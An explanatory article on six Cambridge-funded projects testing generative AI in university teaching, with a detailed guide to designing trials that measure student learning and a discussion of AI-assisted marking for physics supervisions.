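# Cambridge's six projects on AI in university teaching and learning

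## What Cambridge funded and how its teaching works

On 29 October 2026 the University of Cambridge announced six projects that will test how university teaching and assessment can adapt to generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. The University's mission on AI, ai@cam, is funding them. The projects cover architecture, economics, genomic medicine, law, physics and psychology, and each runs for six months in the 2026-27 academic year. No project has reported results. The teams will present their work at a showcase planned for May or June 2027.

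The projects respond to a problem in university teaching. Students already use AI to summarise papers, write code and explore ideas, but much university teaching assumes that a student who hands in good work was able to produce it. Once a chatbot can produce that work, a teacher can no longer judge the student's ability from it. The student may also learn less if writing the essay was how they were meant to learn. But the same tools can explain a topic at midnight or comment on a fourth draft, and few teachers have time to do that for every student.

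### The six projects

ai@cam's *Six Cambridge projects to explore how AI is changing teaching and learning* (2026) gives the teams and their questions:

- In architecture, Michal Gath-Morad asks whether AI tools make students' designs more creative or lead students to settle too quickly on familiar ones.
- In psychology, Matthew Weatherhead is developing an AI coach that questions students about scientific papers, to find out whether practice with it helps them judge unfamiliar research on their own.
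- In physics, Will Handley and Toby Lovick of the Institute of Astronomy want to know whether AI can help Cambridge's small-group teachers prepare and give feedback while keeping the personal conversation intact.
- In law, Antoinette Nestor of Girton College is designing mock classes in which students check AI-generated legal research against the original authorities and defend their conclusions.

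The remaining two projects are in economics and genomic medicine. At least one of them must cover new ways of assessing programming skills, because ai@cam lists that among the subjects of the six projects and none of the four teams above works on programming.

### Who is paying, and why

ai@cam has been running for three years, and most of its work so far has had little to do with teaching. ai@cam's *Annual Report 2025-26* counts 29 research and development projects for the year, among them tools for detecting dementia early and a service that forecasts wheat disease in nine countries.

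It has one earlier project on education, OpRaise, led by Deborah Talmi of the Department of Psychology, in which researchers compared AI with human markers of student work. They found the two broadly comparable, except that the AI gave fewer very high and very low marks. That difference matters at a university that awards degrees by class, because it would most affect the best and weakest students. The problem is hypothetical for now, because the University of Cambridge's *Generative AI and Education* allows examiners to use AI to word their own comments but not to upload students' work to it.

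The new programme more closely resembles one that ai@cam ran for administrative staff in 2025-26, which also combined seed money, technical help and regular meetings between teams. More than 40 teams applied to the earlier programme, and ai@cam funded eight.

In the October announcement, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning who chairs ai@cam, justified the new programme mostly by universities' need to understand how AI tools affect the growth of knowledge, expertise and independent judgement, and where the tools can make teaching more effective. Jessica Montgomery, ai@cam's director, stressed that Cambridge's teachers can try different approaches and share the results, helping the University make better-informed decisions. Montgomery had given another reason when the call opened, saying in ai@cam's *Cambridge educators invited to shape the future of teaching and learning* (2026)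 that ai@cam wanted to back the people who understand teaching at Cambridge. As a result, the people running the trials are often testing their own teaching. They know the course and the students well, but they may also want the new approach to work.

### The call for proposals

ai@cam invited applications in July 2026 and closed the call on 24 September. Anyone who shapes undergraduate or postgraduate teaching could apply, from professors and examiners to course administrators. The terms are in ai@cam's *AI for Teaching and Learning*. Each project receives up to £10,000, so the six together cost at most £60,000. Teams can spend the money on things like software subscriptions, development, or collecting the views of students and staff. It would hardly cover a researcher's salary for six months, so much of the labour presumably falls on people who already have teaching to do.

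The teams also get technical help from machine learning engineers at Accelerate Science, a Cambridge programme that trains researchers to use AI. In sessions called the AI Clinic, the engineers help teams scope and set up their projects during the autumn. A team that needs a lot of software written has to make its own plans for that work.

The timetable is tight. ai@cam planned an opening workshop for November 2026, a closing showcase for May or June 2027, and a second workshop in between. Cambridge's academic year has three terms: Michaelmas (October to December), Lent (January to March) and Easter (April to June). A team that spends the autumn on set-up therefore has only Lent, and perhaps the beginning of Easter, to teach with what it has built. Each team must also obtain its own ethics approval. If the approval or the tool is late, there is no other full term before the showcase in which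 to teach with it.

Applicants had two A4 pages to make their case. ai@cam told them that a strong proposal starts with an important question about teaching or learning, not a particular AI tool. Starting with the question makes it easier to notice when a simpler tool would work. For example, in the recent programme for administrative staff, a team in Education Services set out to automate the checking of students' exam choices against the regulations, which takes weeks of staff time every year. The team found that ordinary Python scripts could do most of the checking, and that AI was useful mainly for refining and checking the code.

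ai@cam set out five criteria for judging the proposals:

1. how important the question is to teaching and learning at Cambridge;
2. how good the proposed way of investigating it is;
3. how well the team has thought about risks, including academic integrity, fairness between students, data protection and the relationship with students;
4. whether the team can deliver the project in six months;
5. how useful the resulting insight is likely to be to other colleagues.

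The second criterion required applicants to explain what they hoped to learn and how they would understand what happened, but ai@cam did not prescribe a method. It did not ask for a control group (students who do not get the new treatment, for comparison) or an unaided test, in which students work without AI so that the team can see what they have learned. Each project must produce something that colleagues can use or learn from. This can be evidence about how an approach works, but a redesigned part of a course, teaching materials, a tool or a guide also qualifies.

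So a team could meet its terms in full by producing a well-made toolkit, without measuring what students gained from it. It would be odd to demand much more for £10,000 a project, and ai@cam has said it wants to hear about approaches that fail as well as ones that work. Still, anyone judging the projects next summer should distinguish between whether a team delivered what it promised and whether students learned more as a result. The psychology team plans to test whether students learn more by comparing those who use its coach with those who do equivalent exercises without it. The law team's stated product is a toolkit for supervisors, so it will be much easier to tell whether the team delivered it than whether students learned more.

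Other universities have put much more money, or a different kind of support, into the same problem. Stanford is spending $10 million on grants for departments to redesign entire undergraduate majors, including what students should do without a chatbot. Departments can apply from the winter quarter of 2027 for up to $750,000 over one to two years, according to *Stanford invests $10 million to rethink majors for the AI age* (Stanford Report, 2026). Jay Hamilton, the vice provost in charge, likened doing a task without AI to building a muscle (Weiner, 2026, *$10 million grant set to aid curriculum changes amid AI rise*). The largest Stanford grant would be worth several times Cambridge's whole £60,000 programme, which funds six small trials and shouldn't be expected to produce a new curriculum. The London School of Economics releases each of its AI and Education Fellows from teaching for one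 term and provides a specialist to help redesign a course. In return, it expects an AI-integrated course and an open-access case study. It has named eleven fellows, two of whom begin their release in 2026-27. Oxford's programme is probably the most similar to Cambridge's. It supported 12 projects with expertise and technical resources in 2024-25, and Oxford's Centre for Teaching and Learning has already published their findings.

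### Tripos, College and supervision

Cambridge teaches in an unusual way, and several of the projects make sense only with that in mind. An undergraduate degree course, together with its examinations, is called a Tripos. According to the University of Cambridge, each Tripos consists of one or more Parts, and a student completes a number of Parts to qualify for the BA. In law and economics, these are Part IA, Part IB and Part II, one for each year. Students receive a class for each Part, and those who started in or after October 2020 also receive an overall class at the end of the degree, calculated by a formula that differs between Triposes.

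Faculties and Departments, which belong to the University, give the lectures, seminars and practicals. The Colleges, which are separate legal bodies, are responsible for supervisions. In a supervision, an expert in the subject, called a supervisor, discusses work with a small group of students. Murray Edwards College's *Director of Studies* puts the group at one to five students, who generally hand in work beforehand. A physics student, for example, might attend lectures with the whole year, work through a sheet of problems alone, submit the answers, and then use the supervision to go over the parts they could not solve. But the University of Cambridge does not require written work every time, and a supervision can instead consist of a close reading, a presentation or a general discussion.

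The College appoints an academic, called the Director of Studies, to oversee its students in a subject. The Director of Studies finds supervisors, advises students on which courses to choose, and reads the reports that supervisors usually write each term, which the students also see.

The University of Cambridge's *An explanation of the Cambridge undergraduate supervision system* reports that from 2016/17 to 2020/21, an average of 4,800 supervisors a year gave nearly 250,000 supervisions, or about 52 each. Roughly half of the supervisors were postgraduates or early-career researchers, and they gave about 30% of the supervisions. These shares are approximate because supervisors reported their own category from a short list. Around 1,150 supervisors a year were new. The standard training, which postgraduates must take before they teach, is a three-hour workshop with about an hour of reading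 beforehand and another hour afterwards.

Two of the six projects, in physics and law, are making things for supervisors to use. If the tool or toolkit is to spread beyond the volunteers who helped develop it, it has to work for a doctoral student in their first year of supervising who has had five hours of training. Supervisors receive one payment for the whole job, including preparation and marking, with no specified hourly rate, so any extra preparation time is unpaid.

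Supervisions are also difficult to use in an experiment. Supervisors decide what to cover and how, according to what their students need, so there is no standard supervision to serve as a baseline. The University itself acknowledges that the delivery and quality of this work "has no distinct standards by which it can be judged". Two students on the same course may have supervisors who set different work and teach in different ways, so a difference between those students at the end of the year could come from the supervisors rather than AI.

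### Formative work, summative assessment and the rules on AI

Work for a supervision is formative, meaning that the supervisor sets it for practice and feedback and it does not count towards the degree result. Assessment that does count, such as a Tripos examination, is summative. In summative assessment, the worry is that AI will make marks unfair. A student who has a chatbot write a supervision essay gains no marks, but misses the practice, and the supervisor can't see where the student is stuck.

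Cambridge's rules on AI follow the same division. Students commit academic misconduct if they pass off unacknowledged AI content as their own in a summative assessment, unless the instructions for that assessment say otherwise. For private study and formative work, the University allows "appropriate" use of AI and leaves each department, faculty or college to define the word. It has no single policy on AI in education because, according to its *AI Policy Framework*, subjects and styles of teaching vary too much for one policy to fit. The framework includes a template for local adaptation.

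Students therefore depend on whatever their own course has written down. In 2026 the Education Committee of the General Board, the body responsible for the University's academic policy, asked for every Tripos to have clear guidance for students on generative AI before the new academic year began. The committee wanted the guidance to cover formative and supervision work too, where the misconduct rule is of little help to students.

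One example of such guidance comes from engineering, which is not among the six funded fields. The Cambridge University Engineering Department's *Use of Generative AI Policy* (2026), which the Faculty Board approved in June, uses "must" for rules whose breach might be misconduct and "should" for advice. Unless an assessment brief says otherwise, students must declare all use of AI in summative work. They must not have AI generate text for submission until they have written a base of their own, and they must not use it to produce their references. Students who cannot explain a piece of submitted work will lose marks for it even if there is no evidence of misconduct.

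The Department's guidance on formative work is only advisory. It recommends against using AI to complete examples sheets, the problem sets that students take to supervisions, because students find and get past the difficult concepts by solving problems, and by failing to solve them at first. The Department believes that students learn little when AI does most of the sheet. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim, and it may well be truer of a student who copies out an answer than of one who asks for a hint after an hour of trying.

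ai@cam's programme could help the people who write the guidance with claims of this sort. ai@cam says that the programme does not replace the committee's process but can supply evidence for later guidance. The findings will come too late for the guidance that the committee wanted in place before October 2026. The six teams report in May or June 2027, so the rules for students in 2027-28 are the first that could reflect the findings.

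## How to test whether students have learned

Cambridge's Department of Engineering believes that students learn little from an examples sheet when AI does most of it. The finished sheet shows how well a student does the problems with AI, but to test that belief, the teacher needs to know how well the student can do similar problems afterwards without it. Sometimes only performance with AI matters, for instance when a research group needs a graph and it doesn't matter whether anyone learned to plot it. But a degree certifies what the student can do, so a team that wants to show learning will need to test students without AI.

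### Better practice, worse exams

Performance and learning can even move in opposite directions. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the journal PNAS in 2025) showed this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. About fifty maths classes took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. The teacher went over a topic, then students practised on set problems and sat an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

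Only the practice period differed between the groups:

- The control group practised with the textbook and course notes.
- The "GPT Base" group also had a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ordinary ChatGPT.
- The "GPT Tutor" group had the same chatbot with longer instructions. Teachers supplied the correct solution and the common mistakes for each problem, and the instructions told the model to give hints and never the full solution.

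An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores, converted here to marks out of 100:

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 14 higher (+48%) | 5 lower (−17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 36 higher (+127%) | no detectable difference |

Students with the plain chatbot scored 5.4 marks below the control group's average of 32, which is a difference of 17%, not 17 marks. To compare exams with different scales, researchers usually convert the difference between two groups' average scores into an effect size by dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The control group's standard deviation was 27.7 marks, so the effect size is about −0.2. In a typical class of 100, a fall of that size would take a student from the middle to about 58th place. This is a modest effect, but the same tool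 had seemed to improve students' work by half.

This may be because students mostly copied GPT Base's answers. In the chat logs, their most common message was a request for the answer. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time, and its mistakes lowered students' practice scores. But where it tended to make errors of logic on a practice problem, Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that its users did worse on the matching exam problem. If students had been studying the faulty solutions, we would expect them to repeat the errors in the exam. This evidence is indirect, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways: it gave hints, and it had the right answers.

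GPT Tutor is perhaps the more useful warning for Cambridge, because its students did very well in the practice sessions but learned only about as much as students with a textbook. The estimate is fairly precise, with a margin of error that rules out a benefit or harm of much more than 0.1.

### Setting up a trial

Most research on AI in education is weaker than this. Stanford's AI Hub for Education had collected 1,686 papers relevant to schools by the end of June 2026. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, AI Hub for Education, 2026) identified only 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Many of the others did compare groups. The latest batch of 868 papers contained 201 randomised trials or quasi-experiments (studies that compare groups without assigning people to them at random), but only 32 papers met the standard. So a team needs to get several things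 right besides having two groups, roughly in the following order.

A project team should start by writing down what students will be able to do if the teaching works, precisely enough that a colleague could set the test. For example, they could write "solves an unseen problem on rotating bodies in 20 minutes without notes" rather than "understands mechanics better", which is too vague to test.

The team should also choose its main measure before seeing any results. If it measures ten unrelated things and the AI affects none of them, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold for significance. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. When the students later wrote without AI, those who had used it earlier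 did better on style, clarity and relevance but no better on overall quality. A researcher who picked the measure afterwards could report a success or a failure from the same essays. Bastani and colleagues guarded against this by pre-registering their study, which means they published their plan before they collected data.

The control group should do whatever students would otherwise have done in that time, but researchers often get this wrong. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes how Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at an American community college, audited 14 of the 39 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies) on AI in education. In one of the underlying studies, nursing students spent three hours a week studying with an instructor and AI, while the control group had no study sessions. The AI group did better in the test, but the extra studying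 could explain that.

A trial gives a clearer answer when its groups differ in fewer ways. In a later trial by Hamsa Bastani, Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung and others, both groups had the same AI tutor, and only the order of the practice problems differed. Students whose problems came in a personalised order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in exams, according to the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*. This isolates the effect of the ordering, but it can't show whether the tutor is better than no tutor. The equivalent exercises in Cambridge's psychology project similarly keep the effect of extra practice from being mistaken for a benefit of the coach.

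A computer should then assign students to the groups at random, preferably after everyone has taken a short baseline test. If students choose for themselves, the keenest may all pick the AI, and their keenness could explain any later difference between the groups. A supervisor who offers the tool to "the ones who'd get most out of it" causes the same problem. Some students will complain that half the class is missing out. A waiting list, which gives the control group the tool after the last test, usually answers this. The complaint also assumes that the tool helps, which was not true of GPT Base.

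Time on task is harder to handle. In a Brazilian trial by Barcaui (2025), which Walker and colleagues include, 85 business students prepared a presentation with ChatGPT or with traditional resources. The ChatGPT users did worse on a surprise test 45 days later, but they also reported spending 3.2 hours on the work, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. They may have done worse because ChatGPT taught them badly or because they studied less. A team can fix the hours to find out whether an hour with AI teaches more than an hour without it, or let students work as long as they like and record the hours to find out what happens when they have the tool in ordinary life. Both questions are reasonable, but a team should decide which one it is asking. Contractor and Reyes set a time limit and found that students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching for information.

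After the teaching, both groups take the same supervised test without AI. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes a course at Brown University that had supposedly banned AI. Students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm and 49% on a supervised final. The exams were different and many students dropped the course in between, so the gap doesn't measure cheating exactly, but nobody could use the 96% as evidence of learning. The markers should not know which group a script comes from. Bastani and colleagues hired graduate students from outside the school as markers, because teachers have expectations of their own students.

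Supervised tests also provide the closest thing to evidence on the Department of Engineering's claim. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses records from an online maths platform before and after the release of ChatGPT, comparing word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to enter. After the release, older students spent less time on word problems when unsupervised. On supervised questions that tested what they had retained, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. Nobody recorded who used AI, so its role is inferred from the timing. But any other explanation would have to account for why results on word problems fell relative to those on graph problems.

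Finally, the team should repeat the test some weeks later, because students forget. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the group with AI scored higher on the immediate test and, by a smaller margin, on another a week later. A longer gap can fit into a term. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) randomly assigned students in a programming course in week 8 and included a delayed test on paper in the supervised final exam, about six weeks later. The immediate test was a take-home task with chatbots available, so only the delayed test can show what students knew by themselves.

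What students do between the teaching and a later test also affects the result. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks after a session in which they attempted problems with AI before any instruction. Whether the learning lasted depended on how the students practised afterwards. A Cambridge team could test at the end of Lent term and again early in Easter term, but most students in both groups will have revised for their Tripos examinations in between. The comparison is still fair, though the revision may well shrink the difference between the groups.

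### How many students a trial needs

Two groups of students will differ somewhat by luck, and a small trial can't tell luck from a real effect. There is a handy rule for the number of students that each group needs:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the effect size the team hopes to detect. The 16 comes from two conventions. If the AI has no effect, the trial should have only a 5% chance of finding one. If the AI has an effect of size d, the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting it, known as 80% power. The corresponding values on the bell curve are 1.96 and 0.84, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is 15.7, or about 16.

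To detect an effect of 0.5, each group needs 16/0.25 = 64 students. For 0.2, it needs 16/0.04 = 400. The harm from the plain chatbot in Turkey was about 0.2, so a two-group trial would need 800 students to detect harm of about that size, more than almost any Cambridge course could supply.

Unfortunately the rule also assumes that students' scores are independent, and students who share a supervisor have something in common. Suppose that 20 supervisors with 10 students each join a trial, that all of a supervisor's students are in the same group, and that the correlation between students of the same supervisor is 0.1. (This means that a tenth of the variation in scores lies between supervisors.) The 200 students then carry less information than 200 unconnected ones, by a factor of

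1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

and 200/1.9 is about 105. The trial has the precision of one with 105 independent students, and the smallest effect it can reliably detect rises from 0.4 to about 0.55.

Recruiting more students per supervisor helps little. If each of the 20 supervisors had 20 students, the 400 students would provide about as much information as 138 independent ones. Forty supervisors with five students each would provide slightly more, equivalent to about 143 independent students, with only 200 students in total. A team with limited time should therefore recruit more supervisors.

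A study can avoid most of the loss by splitting each supervisor's students between the two groups, because the differences between supervisors then largely cancel out. This works for a tool that students use alone, as long as they don't share it. It works less well for a tool that helps supervisors prepare, because they can't easily forget the AI's ideas when they teach students in the other group.

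### Two sections of one course

These numbers help in interpreting a trial that at first looks much like one a Cambridge team might run. *Allowing Generative AI in Class* (Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield, 2025) compared two sections of a competition economics course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The same instructor taught both on the same days, with the same slides, homework and exams. The 29 students in the afternoon section could use AI if they disclosed it, and spent half of the first lecture learning to use it well. The 28 students in the morning section had to work without AI, and attended a parallel session on how to study without it. Both sections took two supervised exams on paper.

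Allowing students to use AI made no detectable difference to their exam scores. On the first exam, the AI section scored 5.3 points higher, but the gap fell to 1.6 points once the researchers adjusted for previous grades and background. On the second exam, the AI section scored 1.4 points higher before the adjustment and 2.0 points lower after it. None of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level.

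The economics trial was too small to rule out an effect of AI on learning. With 28 students in each group, the rule gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.75, or roughly 8 points on the second exam. The trial would probably have missed an effect as large as the one in Turkey, which would have been about 2 points. GPT Tutor made no detectable difference to exam scores either, but the Turkish trial had enough students to show that any difference was small.

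In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, however, the instructor, Rojas (writing as rojasc), points out that the AI section did better on nearly every measure and suggests that a larger sample might confirm a real benefit. But all the measures come from the same 57 students, so a slightly stronger class would lead on most of them. Half of the morning section had transferred from other institutions, compared with a quarter of the afternoon section, and transfer students tended to score lower. The AI section's small lead in final grades disappeared when the researchers adjusted for previous grades.

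The instructor had given AI to the afternoon section because morning students usually did a little better, so that a false benefit from AI would be less likely. This choice adds a bias of unknown size. With only one class in each condition, no calculation can separate the effect of AI from other differences between the classes, such as a livelier group in the afternoon. The previous grades explained about a third of the variation in scores on the second exam, and a baseline that good reduces the required sample by about a third, from 400 a group to about 270. Earlier Tripos marks could serve as the baseline in Cambridge.

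### Why the results differ

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use consistently improves learning. Studies may disagree partly because students used the tool in different ways. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. This is consistent with the Turkish result. But the students chose how to use the AI, and those who asked it for explanations may already have been more interested in the topic.

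The design of the tool also matters, though nobody has fully worked out how. Hints seemed to protect students in Turkey. But Walker and colleagues also review a trial of 199 American college students by Cao and colleagues, in which students who got the answer and an explanation straight away did better than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. One possible reason for the difference is that teachers wrote the guidance for GPT Tutor, whereas Cao's chatbot generated its own and eventually gave the answer. A Cambridge team shouldn't assume that a chatbot is good for learning just because it refuses to give answers.

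Whether a trial counts as a success for AI can also depend on which group is the control. In another of the reviewed trials, biology students with a chatbot that used text and images did better than students with a text-only chatbot, but no better than students who searched a textbook.

Reviewers also count the evidence differently. Deming, an economist who read 75 studies, classed 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative, and became more optimistic as a result. To check whether researchers were withholding bad results, Deming looked at the 14 studies with a confirmed pre-registration and found that 9 were positive, almost the same proportion. The check is sensible but weak. With only 14 studies, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere between about 35% and 87%. Pre-registration also doesn't force researchers to write up a disappointing trial, and Deming could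 only read studies that had been released.

O'Neill's audit gives a reason to worry about this. Barshay reports that two-thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. All 39 meta-analyses found substantial benefits, and a journal has retracted one of them. A few well-designed trials probably deserve more trust than any average across dozens of trials of mixed quality.

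### What usually goes wrong

The most common difficulty is relying on volunteers. Students who sign up for a trial of AI may like AI or extra work. Random assignment among the volunteers still gives a fair comparison, but the result applies only to people like them. Comparing volunteers with everyone else is much worse, because the two groups differed before the trial began. A team can at least compare the volunteers' earlier marks with those of the whole year group.

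Novelty can distort a short trial in either direction. Students may work harder for a few weeks because the tool is new, or they may need those weeks to learn how to use it. In Turkey, students sent more messages per problem to GPT Tutor as the sessions went on. Dolan (2026) also points out in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that the experiment took place when chatbots were still a novelty. A team that records use week by week can see whether enthusiasm is fading, and whether the benefit is fading with it.

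Control students will often use AI anyway, which makes its effects look smaller. At Amherst the homework was take-home essays, and Rojas and colleagues think students in both sections probably used AI for them. The experiment therefore compared permission and training with an unenforceable ban. If 80% of the AI group and 30% of the control group use the tool, the trial will measure only about half of the tool's true effect and will need four times as many students to detect it.

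Removing the control students who broke the rule makes the groups unequal again, because those students may be the most ambitious or the most desperate. The usual solution is to analyse all students in the group to which the computer assigned them, whatever they actually did. Bastani and colleagues did this for five class sessions that went wrong, for example because laptops arrived late. Asking both groups anonymously about their AI use then helps to interpret the result.

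The model may also change in the middle of the trial. If both groups run at the same time, they can still be compared, but the result is an average over two versions of the tool. A change in the model can invalidate a comparison of this year's class with last year's. The team should keep to one version if the supplier allows it, and save the version name, the instructions and the conversations.

It is unclear how much the model version affects learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, reports no significant difference between model versions or between shorter and longer trials, but O'Neill's audit is a reason for caution with such pooled results. The Turkish chatbot got half of its school maths problems wrong. A current model would get nearly all of them right, which might tempt students even more to copy its answers.

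Students' own reports are easy to collect but are unreliable evidence of learning. The GPT Base students did worse in the exam but didn't think they had learned less, while the GPT Tutor students thought they had done better when they hadn't. In a trial in England by Kreijkes and colleagues, 344 pupils studied texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. They preferred the chatbot and found it more helpful, but those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least. A questionnaire is still the right way to find out whether a tool is confusing or pleasant to use, but it can't replace a test of what students have learned.

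### What a small pilot can establish

A project with £10,000 and one term of teaching might recruit 60 students. With 30 in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.73 standard deviations or more, several times larger than the exam effects in the big trials above. A null result would therefore not rule out an effect of the size those trials found.

For some questions, the team can test fewer students by using each one as their own control. Every student learns one topic with AI and another without it, and a computer decides which topic gets the AI. If students' scores on the two topics have a correlation of 0.5, about 32 students in total are enough to detect an effect of 0.5, instead of 128. This design suits separate pieces of knowledge, such as two chapters of a physics course, but not a general skill like reading a paper critically, because students carry over what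 they learn with the AI to the other half of the trial.

Small pilots are good for finding faults. If a tool gives one student in ten a seriously misleading explanation, a pilot with 30 students has a 96% chance of encountering at least one, provided that someone reads the conversations. But a pilot of that size can't show that a tool is safe, because finding no faults among 30 students is still compatible with a true rate of nearly one in ten.

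The pilot can also show whether the test works. If most students score above 90%, the test is too easy to show an improvement, and if two markers disagree on half of the scripts, their marks are too noisy to use. To plan a larger trial, the team needs to know how many students finish, how long they spend, how many control students use AI and how widely scores vary, and the pilot can provide all of these numbers. The team should not plan the trial around the pilot's effect size, though, because with 15 students in each group the margin of error is about 0.7 in either direction. A pilot that finds an effect of 0.4 is therefore compatible with a large benefit and with moderate harm. If several courses used the same test and the same kind of control group, their results could later be combined. Four pilots with 30 students in each group would together be nearly large enough to detect an effect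 of 0.35.

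## Using AI before, during and after small-group teaching

Will Handley and Toby Lovick's physics project is a pilot of roughly this kind, with around 20 supervisors across the physical sciences. ai@cam describes a Cambridge-hosted system that can help supervisors find the difficulties in submitted work, record the discussion and the whiteboard, and give students explanations to revisit afterwards. The team will also look at privacy, accuracy and consent.

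The announcement doesn't cover how supervisors will use the system from week to week, and this matters a lot. For example, a supervisor who reads the scripts before the AI's comments gets something quite different from one who reads only the comments.

### Finding difficulties in students' work

The students' work will mostly arrive as photographs or scans of handwriting. The most common fault at this stage will probably be a missing page. For example, a student forgets to upload page three, and the AI reports that they didn't attempt the second half of question 4. Showing students the pages before they submit would prevent most of these errors. The team also has to decide what other information to give the model. The system can remove the student's name, which adds nothing to the diagnosis, but the previous week's script might help a lot.

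The system can either pass the image to a model that handles pictures or convert the handwriting to text first. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, tried both at University College London and found that passing the image worked better, particularly for diagrams. They then prepared handwritten solutions to undergraduate problems, some perfect and some with common student mistakes, and compared the models' marks with a human's. The models that took images directly made almost no errors on the perfect scripts, but all the models did much worse on the flawed ones. Donaldson and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is judging partly correct reasoning, not reading handwriting.

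They may be right, but the perfect scripts are weak evidence for it. A model that misread a line and filled in the usual physics would also give a perfect script full marks. ChatGPT-4o, the oldest model they tested, had the lowest error on the perfect scripts and one of the highest on the flawed ones, as a generous marker would. Some models did fill in the usual physics when they read diagrams. In one problem, the older models sometimes treated a horizontal force on an object on a slope as parallel to the slope, which is the more familiar version of the problem. The newest models rarely made this mistake.

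A supervisor should watch for two kinds of mistake when an AI reads a student's handwriting. The AI may treat the dot over an x, which means a rate of change, as a speck on the page, and flag an error the student didn't make. It may also insert a minus sign that the student left out, and so miss the student's mistake. The supervisor can catch both in seconds if the system shows the line of handwriting next to the AI's reading of it.

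The instructions to the model also affect its marking. When Donaldson and colleagues withheld the mark scheme from an earlier set of models, ChatGPT-4o gave high marks to nearly everything. Most supervisors have worked solutions and should supply them. In the same early tests, the researchers submitted three solutions at once and suspected that the first influenced the marks for the others. When they later submitted solutions one at a time, the model marks agreed much better with human marks, but they had also switched to newer models.

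For a supervision, the AI should identify the first step that went wrong and suggest why, which is more useful than a mark. In one test script, the student used 0.16 metres for the distance between two plates when the question gave 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a slip and gave 4 out of 5. The human marker gave 1 out of 5 because everything afterwards depended on the wrong number. In a supervision, neither mark counts towards anything, and the supervisor can ask the student whether it was a slip.

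### What the AI's mistakes cost

Suppose a set of scripts contains 8 real difficulties, and the AI flags 10, of which 6 are right. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 6/10, or 60%. Its recall, the share of real difficulties that it flags, is 6/8, or 75%. It raises 4 false alarms and misses 2 difficulties.

A false alarm mostly wastes the supervisor's time. At two minutes a flag, checking all 10 takes 20 minutes, 8 minutes of that on false alarms. If the supervisor doesn't check, the students spend part of the supervision on something they already understood, and a less confident student may start to doubt correct work. A missed difficulty takes up none of the supervisor's time, so it may go unnoticed. The student leaves believing the work was fine, and may not find out otherwise until the exam.

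The team can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. If it instructs the model to flag anything doubtful, the AI might produce 20 flags that include all 8 difficulties. Recall is then 100%, precision is 40%, and checking takes 40 minutes. This is not worth the extra checking for supervisors who read every script anyway, because they will catch many of the difficulties the AI misses. Recall matters much more for supervisors who rely on the flags instead of reading.

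The AI can be useful even if it is no better than the supervisor. Suppose that the supervisor, reading alone, also finds 75% of the difficulties, and that the two miss difficulties independently. Together they would miss 25% of 25%, or about 6%, which is one difficulty in every two sets of scripts. The real gain would be smaller, because a difficulty that is hard for one to spot is often hard for the other. It would also be smaller if the supervisor saw the AI's flags first and checked only what it had flagged. Reading first and comparing afterwards should find the most difficulties, but it saves no time. Since supervisors receive no extra pay for extra preparation, a method that adds 20 minutes to every set of scripts is unlikely to continue after the pilot.

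To measure recall, someone has to list the real difficulties without having seen the flags. Ideally two supervisors would do this separately for some of the scripts, because they won't always agree on what counts as a difficulty. One set of scripts is also far too small a sample. Finding 6 out of 8 difficulties is compatible with a true recall of anything from about 35% to 97%. To estimate a recall of 75% to within 10 percentage points, the team would need about 72 real difficulties, or nine such sets. With 20 supervisors, it could collect those in a fortnight.

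### From psychology essays to physics problems

Cambridge has some evidence on how well AI judges students' work. In OpRaise, ai@cam's earlier project on marking, researchers used psychology essays that students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan had written under normal exam conditions and human examiners had already marked. According to the University of Cambridge's *OpRaise*, the researchers had several AI models mark the same essays and varied the instructions to get the best performance. They also held focus groups with staff and students. The AI broadly agreed with the examiners but gave fewer extreme marks.

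Two features of the design make this result harder to interpret. *The Future of Marking?* (ai@cam, 2025) explains that students volunteered their essays. If weaker students were less willing to volunteer, the sample would contain few bad essays, making a tendency to avoid low marks hard to measure. The researchers had also tuned their instructions to the AI, so an examiner who uses the first instructions that come to mind may get worse agreement.

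The overall agreement is probably a poor guide to how well an AI would mark physics. Human examiners often disagree about an essay, so an AI can be comparable with them and still be some way off any particular mark. Physics problems should be easier to mark because they usually have a right answer and a mark scheme. But a psychology examiner needs a fair overall judgement of the essay, whereas a physics supervisor needs to know which line went wrong. An AI could give the right mark and still explain the student's error incorrectly.

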